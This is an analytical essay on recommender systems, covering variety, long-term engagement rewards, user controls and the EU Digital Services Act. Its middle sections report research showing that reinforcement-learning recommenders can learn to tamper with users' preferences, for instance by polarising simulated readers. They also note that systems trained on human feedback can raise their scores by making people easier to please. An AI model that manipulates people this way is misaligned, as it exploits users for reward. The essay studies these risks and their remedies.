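One study grouped recommendations from four standard algorithms on film and music data by how varied they were, then checked how often each list contained the next item the person chose. On the music data, one algorithm's success rate fell steadily as variety increased, while another's rose and then levelled off. Success rates changed less on the film data. People with short histories reached saturation earlier, so a platform that gives everyone the same amount of novelty may serve its newest users worst.

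These results are weak evidence about tolerance, because the people in the data never saw the lists. An unfamiliar song that someone would have loved counts as a failure if they did not find it on their own. The definition also treats a plateau as saturation. If Ruth enjoyed her feed equally with 10% or 20% unfamiliar episodes, she would count as saturated, even though the extra variety might help her develop a taste for something new.

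Other evidence on short histories is mixed. In *Exploration on Demand* (2025), a language model judge chose exploratory lists in 61% to 73% of cases for users with 50 recorded items, but chose ordinary lists in 52% to 62% of cases for users with 10. Curiosity also had a larger effect on clicks among people who had watched more. But Wang, Huang and colleagues found that most of the gain in satisfying watch time came from casual users. Their system summarised existing interests as well as suggesting new ones, so exploration may not explain that gain. Age may also matter, since the effect on clicks in the curiosity trial was 13.8 percentage points lower for people over 60 than for those who had not given their age.

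People may not watch the varied items they are shown. *NEXT* counted the different videos that appeared on people's screens, so its count could have risen even if people skipped every additional one. In Google's test, exploratory suggestions appeared 41% less often than suggestions based on known interests, because a later ranking model rejected many of them. People were 13.6% more likely to watch the exploratory suggestions they did see, but the model had presumably let through the most promising ones, so this does not prove that it was wrong to reject the others.

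Explaining a recommendation may help a little. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week test on tens of millions of people, in which written explanations increased viewing of titles new to the viewer by 0.2%.

Exploration can also strengthen the habits that a platform hopes to weaken. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* studies a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18%. The researchers' explanation for the effect, which outlasted the campaign, is that the system had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos and the reminders corrected the mistake.

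## Optimising for long-term satisfaction, and the incentive to change the user

Variety rules and reserved places for new items are corrections added to a ranking that optimises immediate engagement. A recommender that optimised long-term satisfaction might need fewer of them, because it would account for the boredom that repetition causes later. Engineers usually build such systems with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time.

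Reinforcement learning treats the user as a state that each recommendation can alter. The state, $s$, might record how often the user clicked on each subject over the past hour, six hours and day. The system recommends item $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the user's response produces a new state $s'$. The long-run value of the recommendation is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\big]$$

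The second term is the value of making the best choices from the new state onwards, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. A $\gamma$ of zero makes the system myopic. Q-learning, a common method, starts with rough guesses for $Q$ and adjusts them after every response.

### Early signals of a late reward

Platforms want people to keep coming back, but a system can't easily trace a return visit to one recommendation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* notes that return visits are also rarer than clicks and happen later. Engineers therefore look for earlier signals that predict whether people will return.

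Pinterest screened about a thousand candidate signals. A useful signal had to appear during a session or soon after it, and predict later visits even after the researchers accounted for the other signals. After adjusting for how much people had seen, they found that browsing many categories lightly was associated with less lasting activity, while exploring several in depth was associated with more. A platform that rewarded variety by counting the categories a person viewed could therefore encourage light browsing instead of deeper exploration.

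Pinterest now credits an image with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, giving more weight to those that come sooner. The engineers call the chain of related images that people click through a "rabbit hole", and their reward favours images that start chains leading to these actions. They report gains in engagement and retention from live tests. They based the approach partly on their finding that people returned about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. But keen users may both stay longer and return sooner, so lengthening someone's session would not necessarily make them return sooner.

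Spotify chose a reward that takes two months to observe. In the 2023 version of *Impatient Bandits*, a podcast's "stickiness" is the average number of days on which new listeners return to it during the 59 days after first hearing it. The median show in the data scored 3.4 days. The system would learn nothing about a new show for two months if it waited for the full figure, so the researchers trained it to predict that figure from the days observed so far.

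Suppose new listeners to past shows returned on average on 1 day in the first week and 3.5 days in total, and each extra day in the first week was associated with 3 more days in total. Listeners to a new show average 1.4 days in their first week. If thousands of people have tried it, the app can predict a total of 3.5 + 3 × 0.4, or 4.7 days. If only a few have, some of the extra 0.4 days is probably luck. An app that attributed half of it to luck would predict 4.1 days. Spotify's model makes this kind of correction using every day observed so far, and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Thompson sampling then gives shows with uncertain predictions a chance to appear.

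With enough listeners, the first eight days explained half of the variation in stickiness between shows, and the first month explained 95%. The researchers tested the method by replaying the records of real listeners to 200 shows. A version that judged shows only by whether people returned the next day did about as well for roughly a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on a few shows that were not the best over two months. A version that waited for the full result had no results to guide its choices for the first 60 days.

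The 2025 version of *Impatient Bandits* adds a live test on a home-page shelf of unfamiliar podcasts. Spotify ranked each show by

$$\text{score} = P(\text{first listen} \mid \text{shown}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{days of listening in 60} \mid \text{first listen}]$$

A true-crime show with a 10% chance of a first listen and an expected 3 days of listening scores 0.3 (0.10 × 3). A history series with a 6% chance and an expected 8 days scores 0.48, so it ranks higher even though fewer people would try it.

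The test involved hundreds of millions of people over two months. The comparison group's system used the same formula but learned stickiness only from first listens at least 60 days old. Using early signals raised listening days per recommendation by more than 50% for recently released shows and by 7% for all shows on the shelf. First listens across the shelf fell slightly, so the increase in later listening came with a small loss of immediate engagement. Spotify credited the shelf only with listening that began there, so the results don't establish whether people listened to more podcasts overall. The results also measure habitual listening, which can include habits people would rather lose.

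### Practising on a simulated user

A half-trained system would annoy real users, so companies prefer to train on logs of past use. But those logs only record how people responded to the old system's choices. Giving extra weight to choices the old system rarely made, as Chaney and colleagues did, can correct for this when each choice is treated separately, but over a sequence the weights multiply. If a new system is ten times as likely as the old one to choose each item in a run of five, one record of that run gets a weight of 100,000, and a few chance records can determine the result.

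Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, avoid this by building a simulated user from the logs and letting the recommender practise on it. They call the problem they address a filter bubble, but what they model is boredom. If $\hat y$ is the user's underlying interest in item $i$, the simulated user's satisfaction at time $t$ is

$$\hat r = \frac{\hat y}{1+e_t}, \qquad e_t = \alpha_u \beta_i \sum_{l} \exp\!\left(-\frac{t-t_l}{\tau}\,\text{dist}(i,i_l)\right)$$

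The sum covers the items $i_l$ that the user has already seen in the session, at times $t_l$. $\alpha_u$ is how easily the user tires of repetition, $\beta_i$ is how much repetition reduces the item's appeal, and $\tau$ sets how fast the effect fades.

Suppose a comedy clip would be worth 6 to Ruth when fresh, but she saw similar clips two and four steps ago. If $\alpha_u$, $\beta_i$ and both distances are 1 and $\tau$ is 2, overexposure is 0.37 + 0.14, or about 0.5, and the clip's worth drops to 4. A fresh science clip worth 5 would be the better choice. In the model, Ruth's interest in comedy can stay at 6 while repetition accounts for the drop, so her boredom is not counted as dislike.

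Oddly, the formula multiplies the elapsed time by the distance between the items. When two videos have identical tags, the distance is zero, so the effect never fades during the session, however long the gap. In the satiation models described earlier, enjoyment can recover.

Gao and colleagues based the penalty on a week of viewing by 7,176 people on Kuaishou. People watched a smaller share of a video when they had seen more videos with the same tag in the past hour. Boredom could explain this, but people who skip quickly also watch less of each video and see more videos in an hour, so the pattern could appear even if nobody got bored.

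To test CIRS, the researchers used records in which nearly every user had watched nearly every video, and made simulated users quit when recommendations became too similar. CIRS earned the most total satisfaction, but when users were very quick to quit, it did worse than the simple prediction model it had learned from. A version without the overexposure term also learned to keep users for the maximum of 100 recommendations, so planning alone could prevent them from leaving. All these results depend on a quitting rule the researchers wrote themselves.

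### What live tests have found

*RecoMind* (2025) reports one of the few direct comparisons between a recommender that plans ahead and one that maximises immediate reward, tested on 40 million users of a video platform. The planning system, trained by reinforcement learning, increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, relative to the other system. However, it planned only to the end of the session, and the model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows that longer sessions are not necessarily better.

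Gains over longer periods have been much smaller. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that values a recommendation partly for the relationship it builds between a viewer and a creator. In a two-month test on a fifth of Kuaishou's short-video users, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper equates gains of this size with millions of additional active users, but 0.021% of even a billion people is 210,000. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a Pinterest experiment, with about 12 million users in each group, that raised clicks on revisited items by about 1%. The effect was larger over seven days than on the same day.

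These tests show that recommender systems can increase use by planning further ahead, but they don't show why. The increase may come from spacing out repeats, learning more about people's interests, or changing what people want.

### When changing the user pays

Suppose Ruth's app can recommend one of two shows on each of two days. She would listen to a history series for 30 minutes on either day. She would listen to a show of furious political commentary for only 20 minutes today, but hearing it would change her tastes so that she would listen for 45 minutes tomorrow.

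| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Total minutes | Total by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History both days | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Commentary both days | 20 | 45 | 65 | 40 |

A myopic app would choose history each day and leave Ruth's tastes unchanged. An app that gave both days equal weight would choose the commentary, as would one that discounted the second day by any $\gamma$ above 2/3. Its designers need not have intended to make Ruth angrier, because they asked only for listening time and changing her is the best way to increase it.

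The arithmetic would be the same if the second show were jazz that Ruth would come to love. A recommender that plans ahead could give people time to get to like unfamiliar music, as Knight's model suggests it should. But a reward based on listening time does not distinguish between helping people develop a taste and manipulating them.

A myopic app can also change Ruth's tastes. If the commentary kept her watching for 31 minutes on the first day, the myopic app would choose it for the extra minute, and her tastes would change just as much. But the app would have made the same choice even if the commentary didn't change her tastes.

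Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use this difference to define when a system exploits "user tampering". It does so if, in at least one situation, it has learned to make a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect preferences. Without that effect, two days of commentary in the original example would bring only 40 minutes, so the planning app would switch to history. The myopic app would not change its choice.

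A simulation tested the idea on users who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Articles from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on their own side's articles later. For left-wing and right-wing users, Q-learning found a strategy that first inferred each user's side, then showed them mostly articles from the other side, and in the second half showed articles from their own side, which they were now more likely to click.

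A rough calculation shows why this could increase total clicks. The "strong left" user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so each right-wing article shown in place of a left-wing one lost 0.3 clicks on average. Showing seven would lose about two clicks. If they raised the user's interest in left-wing articles to the simulation's limit of 75%, the last 15 articles would bring about five extra clicks.

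Yet the strategy earned little more reward than a crude rule that chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one. This suggests that a platform might lose little by avoiding manipulation, but also that a learning system may manipulate people for a very small gain. The researchers built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the simulation shows that such a system can find and use this kind of effect, but doesn't measure how strong it is in people.

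### Keeping recommenders myopic

If planning gives a recommender an incentive to change its users, the simplest remedy is to build one that does not plan. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) sets out the case for this approach and the difficulties with it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by improving its model, by making its readers' interests more predictable, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Designers want only the first. A myopic system has no incentive to do the other two, because they improve only its future results.

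Krueger and colleagues think good arguments and new evidence should change people's tastes, so they don't want recommenders always to preserve them. A myopic recommender fits this aim because it has no incentive either to change people or to keep them as they are.

But myopia is hard to guarantee. Krueger and colleagues devised a simple test in which cooperating lowers a system's score by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. A myopic system should never cooperate. Ordinary learning algorithms passed. They then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of these systems learned to cooperate, although each copy still learned only from its immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores at selection, so they spread.

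A company could do much the same by accident. If it tries many versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best retention after three months, it may select the version that makes users easiest to retain, even if each version optimises only for immediate engagement.

Q-learning also failed in three of five runs, with $\gamma$ at zero and no selection between copies. The system tended to repeat its last action, so it usually cooperated just after cooperating and credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had earned.

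A remedy called context swapping moves each copy of the learning system to a different environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another copy. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Selection between copies made both change faster.

Spotify's formula shows how unclear the boundary can be. It looks myopic because it scores one recommendation at a time and does not plan a sequence. But its reward covers 60 days, so a show that creates a taste for itself scores higher than an equally enjoyable one that doesn't. This creates an incentive to change listeners, though most may be glad of the listening habits Spotify wants them to form.

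A myopic system also can't plan to rest a favourite or give the user time to get used to unfamiliar music. It can still reinforce interests unintentionally, as the greedy system did in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) therefore argues that designers should let systems plan and explicitly make them avoid harmful changes.

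### Penalising unwanted change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed that proposal in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose. The model infers people's preferences and predicts how a new recommender would change them. A company could then examine the predicted changes before releasing the recommender.

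To decide which changes are suspicious, Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted preferences with two baselines that they consider fairly safe. These are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop after seeing random recommendations. They call the changes under random recommendations "natural" preference shifts. The penalised system maximises the sum of three values for each item: its value under the user's current preferences and its value under each baseline.

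If the planning app used only the first baseline, it would score Ruth's two days of history at 60 + 60 = 120 and the commentary at 65 + 40 = 105, so it would choose history.

In a simulation of ten recommendations per user, the averages were:

| System | Engagement | Same items valued by initial tastes | Same items valued by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
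| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, planning raised engagement by leading people to enjoy items they would previously have found worthless. The myopic system changed people in the same direction, though less. The penalty prevented most of this change. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the penalised planner's engagement is about 30% below the unpenalised planner's, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily. It is even a little below the myopic system's.

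The researchers designed the simulation so that a system could score higher by changing users, because people with certain tastes were more predictable. They also assumed they knew how people with given preferences choose between items. A user model learned from data still ranked the systems correctly, but it gave the unpenalised planner a combined score of 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A company relying on such a model might notice the problem but underestimate it.

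Choosing a baseline is harder than calculating the penalty. If the baseline is Ruth's initial tastes, her discovery of jazz counts as a departure just as her growing anger does, so a strong penalty would block both. The random baseline allows some change, but a random feed also influences people. If most of a catalogue is celebrity gossip, a random feed will show mostly gossip, and there is little reason to call the result natural. Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines leave out many harmless changes and suggest investigating large departures further.

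Kasirzadeh and Evans consider another form of protection, in which the system learns a fixed model of the user's tastes and is rewarded according to that model instead of actual clicks. The system would then gain no reward from changing the user. But someone who became interested in politics through friends would keep getting the old feed, because the model would not include the new interest.

### Rewarding what people endorse

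A third reply is that the problem lies more in the reward than in the planning. If the system optimised for satisfaction that people endorse on reflection, it would have less incentive to make Ruth angry, since she might listen to the commentary for 45 minutes and still say it was a waste of time.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) gives some reason to think that planning ahead can serve users' interests. In its model, most people prefer popular items and a minority prefer niche ones, but the platform doesn't know which group each person belongs to. Optimising for engagement can serve users badly, while first offering a mixture of items lets the platform learn what each person likes and serve them much better. As the platform looks further ahead, this policy comes close to the best possible result for both users and engagement. However, the platform in this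 model only has to discover people's preferences, and it gains nothing by changing them.

When preferences can change, asking a better survey question does not remove the incentive to change users, because today's recommendations help shape the person who answers tomorrow's survey. If the commentary persuades Ruth that it is the only honest show available, she will endorse it sincerely, so a system that plans for high survey scores has an incentive to persuade her. Krueger and colleagues point out more generally that a system trained on human feedback can improve its score by making people easier to please.

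Platforms could ask users about changes in their tastes as well as about individual items. Before a new pattern of recommendations begins, an app could ask Ruth whether she would like to become a regular listener to political commentary, and months later ask whether she is glad she did. The new recommendations would not yet have influenced her first answer. But people can't always judge a taste they have never had, so Ruth might refuse jazz as firmly as commentary. If her two answers conflicted, someone would still have to decide which should count.

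How much real platforms change people in this way is also unknown. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how often manipulative shifts occur in practice, and the live tests described here recorded only behaviour. A platform could learn more by showing the planning and myopic groups the same unpersonalised selection for a few weeks after a test and comparing what they chose. Comparing their normal feeds would not be enough, because those would still reflect what the recommender had learned during the test.

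## Autonomy, user control and the duties of platforms

Even if a platform knew exactly how its feed changed people, it would still have to decide which changes it had a right to cause. In *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) say that a recommender can wrong someone by making them worse off or by violating their rights. They add that exposing people to a risk can also be wrong, even if no harm follows, and compare this to negligent medical treatment, which wrongs a patient even if the patient recovers.

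Boredom makes people worse off. If Ruth's podcast app plays her the same comedian every morning, her mornings are duller, but it would be odd to say the app has violated her rights. The main objections to narrowed exposure and manipulation, however, concern rights, so they can apply even when users are content.

### Narrowing without consent

Suppose again that the app stops recommending history because Ruth once skipped two episodes. The objection to this can be set out in three steps:

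1. People are entitled to know about restrictions that others place on their options, and to reject them.
2. A personalised feed restricts what people are likely to see, using inferences they have neither seen nor approved.
3. The feed therefore wrongs them, even if they are happy with what remains.

Editors and shopkeepers also leave things out, as defenders of recommender systems can point out, but everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same edition, so readers can learn its leanings and allow for them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that personalised filters are more troubling because they differ for each user and their workings are hidden. Most people underestimate how much these filters have shaped what they find, which makes it hard to compensate.

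The word "restricts" may be too strong, since Ruth can still search for history, though the restriction is more serious if she wouldn't think to search. The argument is also more about secrecy than narrowness. If the app notified Ruth that it had dropped history and offered to bring it back, the second premise would be false, even if her feed stayed as narrow.

### Exploiting impulses

Another argument concerns the clips that Ruth watches after she has had enough:

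1. It is wrong to profit by getting people to act against their own considered wishes.
2. A system that maximises watch time will favour clips that are hard to stop watching, whenever those clips lengthen sessions.
3. A platform that knowingly profits from such a system therefore wrongs the people who stay longer than they want to.

A company may answer that it never intended this. Milano and colleagues judge a recommender by its behaviour and effects, not by intentions. That seems right for the system itself, which has no intentions. For the company, it matters whether it acts knowingly. It might not foresee at launch that people will regret their sessions, but once its own surveys show this, it can't claim that it didn't know.

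The line between temptation and exploitation is hard to draw, but the objection to a recommender system grows stronger the more closely it fits its temptations to one person's weaknesses. A bakery that lets the smell of bread drift into the street also works on people's impulses, but it doesn't learn which smell each passer-by finds hardest to resist or keep tempting them once they are home.

The second premise is partly empirical. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that engagement and welfare can diverge in this way, but not how often they do. The objection also applies less to a platform that checks its rankings against satisfaction surveys than to one that relies on watch time alone.

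### Losing common knowledge

The last argument is about the public rather than the individual user. Citizens who make decisions together need some shared facts and need to hear the main arguments on each side. If every feed follows individual taste, people may miss some of these facts and arguments. Personalisation could then damage public debate even if every user were satisfied.

Nguyen shows how this could happen without anyone behaving badly, using the example of a person whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person hears about everything new in opera and ballet, but might miss developments in rap, or the fact that their country is sliding into fascism. Each friend is a good source, but the network as a whole leaves too much out.

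A selective feed can also make people overconfident. Suppose Ruth thinks it 50% likely that rent control does more harm than good, and then hears five presenters who all say that it does. If they reached their views independently, and each was twice as likely to say so if it were true, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{all five agree} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{all five agree} \mid \text{false})} = 1 \times 2^5 = 32$$

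Her confidence should rise to about 97%. But if the app recommends only presenters who oppose rent control, the probability that all five agree is 1 whether or not they are right, so their agreement should leave her at 50%. The presenters' arguments may still be good, but she should not treat the number who agree as evidence. Nguyen, borrowing from Wittgenstein, compares this mistake to reading a stack of identical newspapers and taking each copy as further proof of the headline.

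The evidence on political feeds weakens this argument, because most people in those studies saw some content from the other side. Critics who complain of both filter bubbles and homogenisation also need to say what they want people to have in common. A recommender that recommends the same hits to everyone gives people more shared knowledge, though perhaps not of the facts that voters need.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

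Nguyen argues that people can fail to take in other views for two reasons. In an "epistemic bubble", relevant voices are missing. A filter bubble can produce one, but so can moving to a neighbourhood of like-minded people. Members of what Nguyen calls an echo chamber may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them.

Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber is narrower than the one used so far, which covers any setting where repeated like-minded content reinforces a belief. For Nguyen, an echo chamber is a community that treats outsiders as unreliable or dishonest and gives its own members unusually high trust. Members must also share certain core beliefs, including beliefs that justify distrusting outsiders.

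The example comes from research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella on the American radio host Rush Limbaugh and other conservative media. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole, used a private vocabulary, and told listeners why his opponents said what they said. Listeners who accepted this had a reason to dismiss critics before hearing them.

Suppose Ruth's app adds an economist who defends rent control. If she has never heard the case for it, she can weigh what the economist says. But if her favourite host has already told her that such economists are dishonest and will cite a particular study, the host's prediction comes true when the economist cites it, and Ruth may trust the host even more. Nguyen therefore argues that exposure can burst an epistemic bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber.

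The reranking and exploration described earlier can supply missing voices, but they don't give people a reason to trust those voices. A platform can't tell from a log of what it showed whether people lack other voices or distrust them, so it would have to ask them whom they believe and why. Escaping an echo chamber may require rebuilding trust over a long period, and Nguyen doubts that people can always do this themselves. Someone who grew up in one may reason carefully from what they have learned and still go further astray.

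The distinction is persuasive conceptually, but it does not establish how many people are in each situation. Nguyen accepts that a community can both omit outsiders and discredit them. In Bail's experiment, Republicans became more conservative after following an account from the other side. This result fits the theory but could have other explanations, such as irritation with the messages. Distrust may also be deserved, as when a doctor discounts research paid for by a tobacco company, so a platform that set out to reduce distrust would need to judge which sources deserve it.

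### Is imposed variety paternalistic?

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Suppose Ruth tells her app that she wants only comedy, but it makes every fifth episode a history programme and she can't turn this off. The objection is that competent adults are entitled to decide for themselves what to listen to, so the app disrespects her even if the history would do her good.

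Someone also has to decide what counts as good variety. Milano and colleagues discuss proposals for an "ethical filter" and warn that a government could use one to keep citizens from seeing politically sensitive material. They are equally doubtful about a recommender designed to help people live well, since philosophers have disagreed for millennia about what a good life is.

No feed is neutral, because some rule has to order the items. Supporters of variety often give this reply, but the platform's need to choose a rule doesn't settle whether that rule should favour variety.

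The case for adding variety is stronger when the user has not chosen what to exclude. If Ruth never asked for comedy alone, her app has only inferred that preference from what she played and skipped. Offering her some history is a way to find out what she wants. This justifies an occasional trial, but not a permanent quota of history after she has said no.

Another defence of requiring variety in political news is that everyone benefits if voters who hear several sides make better decisions. Such a rule need not be paternalistic, because it serves other people's interests. But this defence needs evidence of a public benefit, and experiments that changed political feeds have found small effects or none. It also doesn't justify requiring variety in entertainment, such as adding history to a comedy feed.

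A platform can avoid much of the autonomy problem by making variety the default and letting people turn it off. Many people would never change the setting, so the platform would still influence them, but this is also true of a default that maximises engagement. The autonomy objection is therefore strong against a fixed quota but weak against exploration or an adjustable default. It hardly applies to spacing out recommendations of a favourite comedian, which gives people more of what they already enjoy.

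### What happened when readers got sliders

If the trouble is that people can't see or change what a system has inferred about them, an obvious remedy is to let them. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, using a political news recommender with 102 American voters in late 2021. Each participant stated their views on eleven subjects, such as abortion and taxes, and their interest in each. The system then offered articles one at a time until they had voted 30 of them up or down, which took about an hour.

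The system scored each article with

$$s = 0.4\, s_r + 0.6 \times \frac{\text{Sim}(u_t, a_t) + \text{Sim}(u_s, a_s)}{2}$$

Here $s_r$ is the predicted chance of an up-vote, based on the article's words. The lists $u_t$ and $u_s$ record the user's interest in each subject and political stance on it, $a_t$ and $a_s$ are the corresponding lists for the article, and Sim measures how well two lists match. Half the participants could only vote, while the rest also had sliders showing the mix of subjects and the political leaning of the system's top 200 articles. Moving a slider changed $u_t$ or $u_s$, so these users directly controlled more than half of the score.

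Each article had a rating from −2 (strongly liberal) to +2 (strongly conservative). The researchers measured extremeness as the average distance from zero, and divided participants into thirds by how extreme their recommendations were at the start:

| Recommendations at the start | Change in extremeness with sliders | Change with votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 |
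| Most extreme third | −0.40 | −0.01 |
| All participants | −0.20 | −0.08 |

People with sliders seem to have moved further in both directions. Most of those who began with partisan articles chose milder ones, while those who began near the centre tended to move away from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers may be looking for a "sweet spot". The pattern is uncertain because the increase in the least extreme third was small enough to be chance, and no difference between the slider and vote-only groups met the researchers' stricter threshold for testing several hypotheses.

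User control did not make the recommendations more varied. The variety of political leanings, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. Recommendations can become more moderate and less varied at the same time. For example, a list with equal numbers of articles at all five ratings scores 1.2 for extremeness and 1 for variety, while a list of only centrist articles scores zero on both. Readers who leave a partisan feed may therefore end up with a narrow centrist one.

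The paper also reports that transparency made people more aware of filter bubbles, but the best evidence for this comes from participants who had no sliders. At the end of the session, both groups agreed about equally that they had seen diverse political views. The researchers then showed the vote-only group a chart of the leanings of the articles they had seen, and that group's agreement dropped substantially. The chart thus changed people's minds about their own reading, which an hour with the sliders had apparently not done. People with sliders felt they had learned more about how recommenders work, but they enjoyed the system less, perhaps because it took more effort.

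The system opened the sliders automatically after every five articles, and again after three down-votes in a row. On an ordinary platform, people have to find the settings and remember to use them. The experiment therefore shows what people may do when the controls are in front of them, but it gives little evidence of how many would look for them.

### Instructions that expire

In October 2026, Facebook announced controls for its main feed and for Reels, its short videos. Users can edit a list of interests the system has inferred, or describe what they want to a chatbot. When they mark a post as interesting or not, the app may ask what they liked or disliked about it, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Instagram said in a statement that such controls became easier to build once language models could describe clusters of content in ordinary words,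 such as "men's fashion". Before that, the system stored interests as numbers that users would not have understood.

Trattner notes that Meta combines these instructions with the many signals it already uses. A newly added interest gets extra weight only for a limited period, according to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026). On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can post a request that begins "Dear Algo", which affects their feed for three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Facebook's older "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, described in Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), also changed a post's ranking score only temporarily.

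A temporary instruction works better for adding a subject than for removing one. Suppose Ruth's app scores true crime at 0.6, most other subjects at 0.4 and history at 0.2. She asks for less true crime, and the app lowers its score to 0.3 for a month. It stops showing her true crime, so it gets no new data on her interest in the subject, and when the month ends, true crime returns with its old score of 0.6. If she asks for more history instead, a boost of 0.3 raises its score to 0.5 and it appears in her feed. The app can then record whether she plays the episodes, and if she does, history may stay in her feed after the boost ends.

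Trattner argues that platforms should distinguish between showing less of a subject, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A pause is the natural remedy for boredom. Excluding a subject makes sense if the system misjudged the person's interest in it or the person's life has changed. Trattner thinks that a pause should last for its stated time even if the person reads one related article, and that platforms should say what they will show instead.

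Engineers have a practical reason for relying on behaviour. Likes and other interactions supply billions of examples, while Meta's explicit feedback buttons supplied far fewer (Meta, 2022). One way round this is to predict the feedback. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, Instagram uses signals such as what someone has reshared to estimate how likely they are to click "Interested" if offered the choice. People who never use the control may therefore get a feed based partly on a guess about how they would use it. If that guess comes mainly from their past behaviour, it may repeat the mistakes the control was meant to correct.

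Controls do not always have much effect. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a test of YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations, with more than 22,000 volunteers. It compared people whose rejections reached YouTube with people whose rejections did not. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and clicking "Not interested" prevented 11%. Mozilla counted any video similar to the rejected one as unwanted, so the low percentages may partly reflect a disagreement about what the buttons are for. Someone who rejects one cookery video may still want to see others. YouTube may have changed the controls since then.

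Even effective controls place a burden on users. Milano and colleagues argue that such controls can shift responsibility from the platform to people who are "only nominally empowered", and that those who understand the technology will be better protected than those who don't. Filters can also reveal sensitive information to the platform, for example when someone blocks videos about miscarriage. People who want something different but can't say what, like most of those interviewed for *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, would get little help from a box that asks them to describe it.

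### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders partly by giving users control over them. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering items must let users switch between them easily. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

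These articles address the argument from consent. Under them, people learn that someone is selecting for them and can opt out of selection by inferred preference, which is what produces a filter bubble. But the articles don't require the alternative to be varied. A list of the most popular videos would need no profile, yet it could bore people or lead everyone to the same items. Leaving a personalised feed may also do little about reinforced beliefs, since people keep the accounts they already follow. Trattner points out that neither article gives users a general right to a full reset.

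Articles 34 and 35 place the duty on the platform instead of the user. The largest services must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from their design, including their recommenders, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The listed risks include harm to fundamental rights, among them media pluralism, and to civic discourse, elections, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Reinforced political beliefs could fall under civic discourse, and narrowed exposure to news under media pluralism. In both cases the risk has to affect society or basic rights, so the articles would be hard to apply to a filter bubble that only keeps Ruth from seeing history podcasts.

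Compulsive use fits the Act more easily. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm users' well-being. This matches the argument about exploited impulses. Changing these features might also widen someone's feed, but that was not the Commission's purpose.

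The Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend that children be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback controls have swift, direct and lasting effects. Platforms don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission uses them to assess whether a platform meets its legal duty to protect minors. Trattner would extend this concern for lasting effects to adults. The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission was still preparing in November 2026, could do so because its scope includes unfair personalisation.

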